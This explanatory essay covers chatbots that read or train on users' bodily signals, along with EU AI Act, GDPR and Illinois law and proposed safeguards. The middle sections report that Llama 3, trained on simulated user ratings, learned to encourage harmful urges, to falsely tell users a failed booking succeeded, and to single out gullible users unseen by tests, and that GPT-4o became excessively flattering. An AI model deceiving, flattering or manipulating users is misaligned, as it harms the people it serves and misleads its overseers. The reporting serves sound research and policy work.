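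There is some reason to doubt that it did. The measurements were taken while participants were speaking, and speaking changes breathing and heart rate. A flashing red light marked their 50-second limit and could have changed their pupil size. These changes may have prompted the model to argue more firmly. Its replies contained fewer questions when sensing was on, but a developer could get that style without sensors by adding a one-line instruction.

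### From a prompt to a habit

The Adelaide experiment did not change GPT-4 Turbo itself. If a developer removed the data and the instructions, the model would argue as it had before. But a developer could save the conversations and train the model to repeat whatever it said before someone changed their opinion. The effects of that training would remain in the model and shape its conversations with people who wear no sensors.

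Experiments with ordinary approval ratings suggest what training on bodily signals might produce. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama 3 8B, a small open model, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users simulated by other language models. Each round of training made well-rated replies more likely and badly rated ones less likely, and the updated model then talked to more users.

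In one setting, users described an urge to take drugs, steal or become violent, and they liked replies that supported it, so Llama 3 learned to encourage the urge. In another, the model tried to book a ticket and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users disliked hearing about errors, so the model learned to tell them that the booking had succeeded. Llama 3 had already been through safety training and seldom behaved like this at the start, but ordinary random variation in its replies produced enough harmful ones for training to reinforce them within a few rounds.

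Even when only 2% of the simulated users in the therapy setting were gullible and rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from the background information in the prompt and gave them that encouragement, while still giving the other 98% sound advice. Treating the two groups differently earns higher ratings than treating them the same. For example, suppose most users rate honest advice 0.8 and harmful encouragement 0.1, while gullible users rate them 0.5 and 0.9.

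| Policy | Average rating with 2% gullible users |
|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.794 |
| Harmful encouragement for everyone | 0.98 × 0.1 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.116 |
| Harmful encouragement for gullible users only | 0.98 × 0.8 + 0.02 × 0.9 = 0.802 |

Targeting scores highest, but it raises the average by less than 0.01, so a developer watching overall satisfaction would see almost nothing.

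Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity also missed the problem. When 2% of users were gullible, the trained model did no worse on them than the original. Adding safety examples, even as three-quarters of the training data, improved the test scores more than the behaviour. When Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming success but learned to talk users out of the trip instead, for example by raising doubts about the weather in New York.

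The researchers designed these users to reward bad behaviour, so the results don't show how often real users would. A milder case occurred in a real product in April 2025, when OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because the model had become excessively flattering. The company later said that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, among other changes, and that these changes had weakened the reward that kept flattery in check.

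Bodily signals could make it easier for a model to target individual users. A model usually has no information about the paid rater who will judge its answer, so it can learn only tricks that work on raters in general. If it received a user's pulse and pupil size at every turn, it would have current information about that person. If users tended to approve of flattery after a certain bodily pattern, training on approval could teach the model to flatter them when that pattern appears. No published experiment appears to have combined live bodily data with this kind of training.

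### What products sense and keep

Cars, headsets, watches and voice assistants already collect signals that could be used in this way, and their makers' promises about the data have different gaps. Since July 2026 every new car in the EU has needed a system that warns distracted drivers, usually with a camera that follows their eyes. Regulation 2019/2144, which requires these systems, also requires them to delete their data immediately after processing and never share it with third parties. A carmaker could therefore hardly use these systems to record drivers' frowns as a training signal for a driving agent. Tesla's owner's manuals describe looser rules for its cabin camera. Footage stays in the car unless the owner turns on data sharing, and Tesla may then receive short clips after a safety-critical event and use them to improve its features.

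The headset in the Adelaide experiment, HP's Reverb G2 Omnicept, gives software a heart rate every second and pupil sizes 120 times a second. Apple set a stricter limit for its Vision Pro in 2024, saying that apps receive what a user selects but not where the user looks. Meta said that its 2022 Quest Pro deleted raw images of eyes and faces after processing them on the headset. But apps could receive the resulting estimates of gaze and facial movement if the user allowed it.

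This exception matters because a reward model can be trained without the images. A record that a user's smile score rose from 0.2 to 0.8 after a particular answer is enough. A company that promises to delete video can therefore still train on users' reactions, unless the promise also covers the features that software has extracted.

Fitbit's Sense 2 watch, released in 2022, measures skin conductance throughout the day. When Google bought Fitbit, it promised the European Commission not to use Europeans' Fitbit health data for advertising for ten years. That promise concerns advertising, not training an assistant. Voice products come closest to training on reactions. Hume AI, for example, has advertised that its assistant learns from users' reactions. OpenAI stated on its help pages in 2025 that it did not train on audio from ChatGPT's voice conversations unless users chose to share it.

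### The European ban on reading emotions

Article 5 of the EU's 2024 AI Act prohibits AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. Companies that break the ban risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover (Pingen, 2025, *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*).

The Act's recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before its articles, help determine what counts as inferring an emotion. In the text published by the Council of the EU, they list emotions such as happiness, anger, amusement and satisfaction. They exclude physical states such as pain and fatigue. They also exclude detecting a smile or frown, unless the system uses it to infer an emotion.

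The European Commission published guidelines on the ban in February 2025. They are not binding, and courts may read the Act differently. The examples in the table come from two law firm summaries, Covington's *European Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (2025) and CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, and from the German regulator's page *Prohibited practices*.

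| System | Position under the ban |
|---|---|
| A call centre tracks its employees' anger by webcam and voice | Prohibited |
| A call centre tracks its customers' emotions by voice | Outside the ban |
| A school monitors students' attention | Prohibited |
| An online language course detects learners' emotions | Outside the ban |
| Software detects a pilot's fatigue to prevent accidents | Outside the ban |
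| Software infers a worker's emotions from written text | Outside the ban |

Whether a system is legal depends more on the setting than on the technology. A chatbot that reads its user's face could be legal at home and illegal when the same person's employer provides it at the office. The tutor described earlier, which adapted its replies to a student's expression, would probably be illegal in a school.

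Under the guidelines, the ban applies only to biometric data, so it does not cover text. Article 3 of the AI Act defines biometric data as personal data from technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics. The GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, defines them more narrowly, as data that also allow or confirm a person's unique identification. Under Recital 14 of the AI Act, the Act's definition should be interpreted in light of the GDPR's, so a company might argue that a few minutes of skin conductance data fall outside the ban because they do not identify anyone. This argument is weaker for the face, eye movement, posture and heart rate, which the recitals list as features that can identify people.

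Emotion recognition outside work and education remains legal but is high-risk, a category with duties such as risk management and human oversight. Those duties were due to apply in August 2026, but Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, adopted that July, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for emotion recognition and certain other uses. It left in place the workplace and education ban, which has applied since 2 February 2025. The Act's transparency rules have applied since 2 August 2026, as the law firm Cobalt notes in *Digital Omnibus on AI*. They require a business to tell people when it uses emotion recognition on them.

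Article 5 also prohibits manipulation, but only if the system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Shifting someone's view of social media by half a point would hardly qualify. Encouraging drug use might, though a company could dispute whether behavior the model picked up by accident in training is "purposefully" manipulative. A related ban covers exploiting people's vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The simulated users whom Llama 3 learned to target were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, and neither trait is on that list.

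### A company that pays raters to wear sensors

Suppose a company in Dublin pays 200 people to compare a chatbot's answers. Webcams film their faces, and wristbands record their pulse and skin conductance. A decoder estimates how satisfied each rater is with each answer, and the company uses the estimates to train its reward model.

Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* explains that the ban applies only if four conditions all hold: someone markets the system, puts it into service or uses it; the system infers emotions; it does so in a workplace or educational institution; and the medical and safety exception does not apply.

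The company's best defence is probably that it is doing research. The Act exempts AI systems developed and put into service solely for scientific research, and it does not regulate work on a product before release. Under the recitals, however, any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act. If the company buys a commercial emotion decoder to help develop its chatbot, the Act therefore seems to apply to the decoder even though the chatbot is unfinished. A decoder that the company built itself is a harder case. Article 3 counts supplying a system "for own use" as putting it into service, so the exemption looks weaker once the decoder scores raters every day as part of normal production.

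The decoder estimates satisfaction, which the recitals list as an emotion. The company could switch to software that only detects smiles. Biometric Update's *EU issues guidelines clarifying banned AI uses* reports that identifying a smile is not emotion recognition, but concluding that someone is happy is. However, if the company's reward formula then counts every smile as approval, the company is drawing much the same conclusion.

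The ban less clearly covers a decoder that predicts which answer a rater will choose without naming any feeling. A choice might count as an intention, and lawyers disagree about whether the ban covers intentions. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* notes that Article 5 mentions only emotions. The law firm Freshfields points out that the Commission's guidelines extend the ban to intentions.

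Raters are at work even if they work from home. According to HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces*, the guidelines also cover recruitment and probation, so the company could not avoid the ban by testing applicants instead. Freelance raters may be less clearly covered. The Global Privacy Assembly's *Resolution on AI and Employment* (2023), an international statement by privacy regulators, includes the management of gig workers in employment, but it does not interpret the AI Act. The safety exception is unlikely to help the company, because it suits systems that protect the person they monitor. Arguing that better-trained AI makes everyone safer would require a very broad reading of it.

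The design described here is therefore probably illegal in the EU, even if raters consent, because the ban has no exception for consent. Using the sensors only to detect drowsiness and give a tired rater's judgements less weight looks much safer, because fatigue is a physical state. The company would have to limit the sensors to detecting fatigue, since the German regulator's examples of banned systems include monitoring students' attention.

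The Dublin company could also hire raters outside Europe. A chatbot trained on their reactions does not read anyone's emotions when Europeans use it, so the ban would not obviously keep it off the European market. But the Act does cover some foreign systems. If the company hired an American contractor to run the decoder and send back satisfaction scores for use in Ireland, the recitals suggest the Act would apply to the decoder.

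### Data protection and an Illinois law

A design that avoids the AI Act's ban still has to comply with the GDPR, which generally forbids using health data without a special justification, such as explicit consent. A pulse recording can reveal an irregular heartbeat, so a company would be wise to treat it as health data even if it only wants to know which answers people like. Video of a face gets the same protection if software processes it to identify someone.

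Consent has to be freely given, and European regulators doubt that employees can freely refuse their employer. The company could make refusal realistic by offering the same work at the same pay without sensors. Raters would also need to be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it.

The Illinois Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 requires a company to get a written release before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, and to explain in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long. People can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. But the law lets an employer make the release a condition of the job, a kind of pressure that makes consent doubtful in Europe.

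The Illinois law also covers fewer signals. It lists scans of the retina, iris, hand and face, along with fingerprints and voiceprints, so it doesn't cover a wristband that records pulse and skin conductance. Facial landmarks might not count either, because a federal appeals court decided in 2024 that the law covers a face measurement only if it can identify someone. Washington State's 2023 health privacy law includes vital signs, but it excludes people acting in an employment context. A paid rater in Seattle could therefore have less protection for her heart rate than a customer using the same wristband at home.

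### Notices, off switches and logs

*Sensed but Not Told* proposes three safeguards for systems that adapt to bodily signals: a visible sign that the data are in use, a mode without sensing, and a log. These safeguards suit a live conversation better than training, where the effects appear later and in conversations with other people.

The sign should show which data reach the model and when the model uses them to adapt a reply. This is more reliable than displaying a guess such as "you seem stressed", which may be wrong. A sign is easy to add, but there is little reason to expect much from it alone, since opinions in the experiment moved about as much after disclosure as before. Users also need to know whether a reading will affect only the next reply or help train a model that other people will use next year, which a light labelled "heart rate in use" does not show.

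An off switch protects people more directly, if it removes both the data and the instructions to act on them and the rest of the service still works. When someone uses it, the developer can delete their recordings before the next training run, but a model already trained on those recordings will keep what it learned unless the developer retrains it. People would have time to withdraw if developers kept the signals separate from the conversations until shortly before training.

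If reserved or privacy-minded people switch sensing off more often than others, the model learns mainly from the reactions of those who leave it on. This adds to any bias from decoders that read some groups less accurately. A company can reduce the problem by giving more weight to the ordinary ratings of people who opt out, so that as a group they have as much influence as they would have had with sensing on.

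The log may be the most useful safeguard for an auditor, though it is the one users see least. It would record which signals were available, when the model received them and which instructions were active. An auditor could then replay a conversation with the signals removed and see whether the model's advice changes. Repeating this for many individual users could expose the kind of targeting that Llama 3 learned, which did not show up in averages or standard tests. For training, the log should also record which decoder scored each reaction and how much that score counted in the reward.

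Such a log could itself become a detailed record of people's bodies. In most cases it would be enough to note that the model received a heart rate, and keep the actual values only for a small group who have agreed to an audit.

### Other people in the picture

None of these safeguards works for someone who walks past the camera. A user who agrees to a chatbot watching her face can't consent for her flatmate, her child or a colleague at the next desk. Other people also spoil the data. If the flatmate laughs at the television while the user reads an answer, a decoder may record the laugh as praise.

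One way to exclude bystanders is to recognise the user and ignore everyone else. The software must then compare each face with a stored template of the user's, so it processes bystanders' faces in order to discard them. This kind of identification falls under the GDPR's stricter rules. A simpler option is to count faces without identifying them and stop recording whenever there is more than one. This loses data from homes and offices where people are often together, and it still records a bystander who sits down alone in front of the laptop.

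Sensors that touch the skin, such as wristbands and finger electrodes, largely avoid recording bystanders because they measure only the wearer. But they seldom show whether a reaction is positive, so a developer who stops using cameras to protect bystanders will have to ask users more often what they thought.
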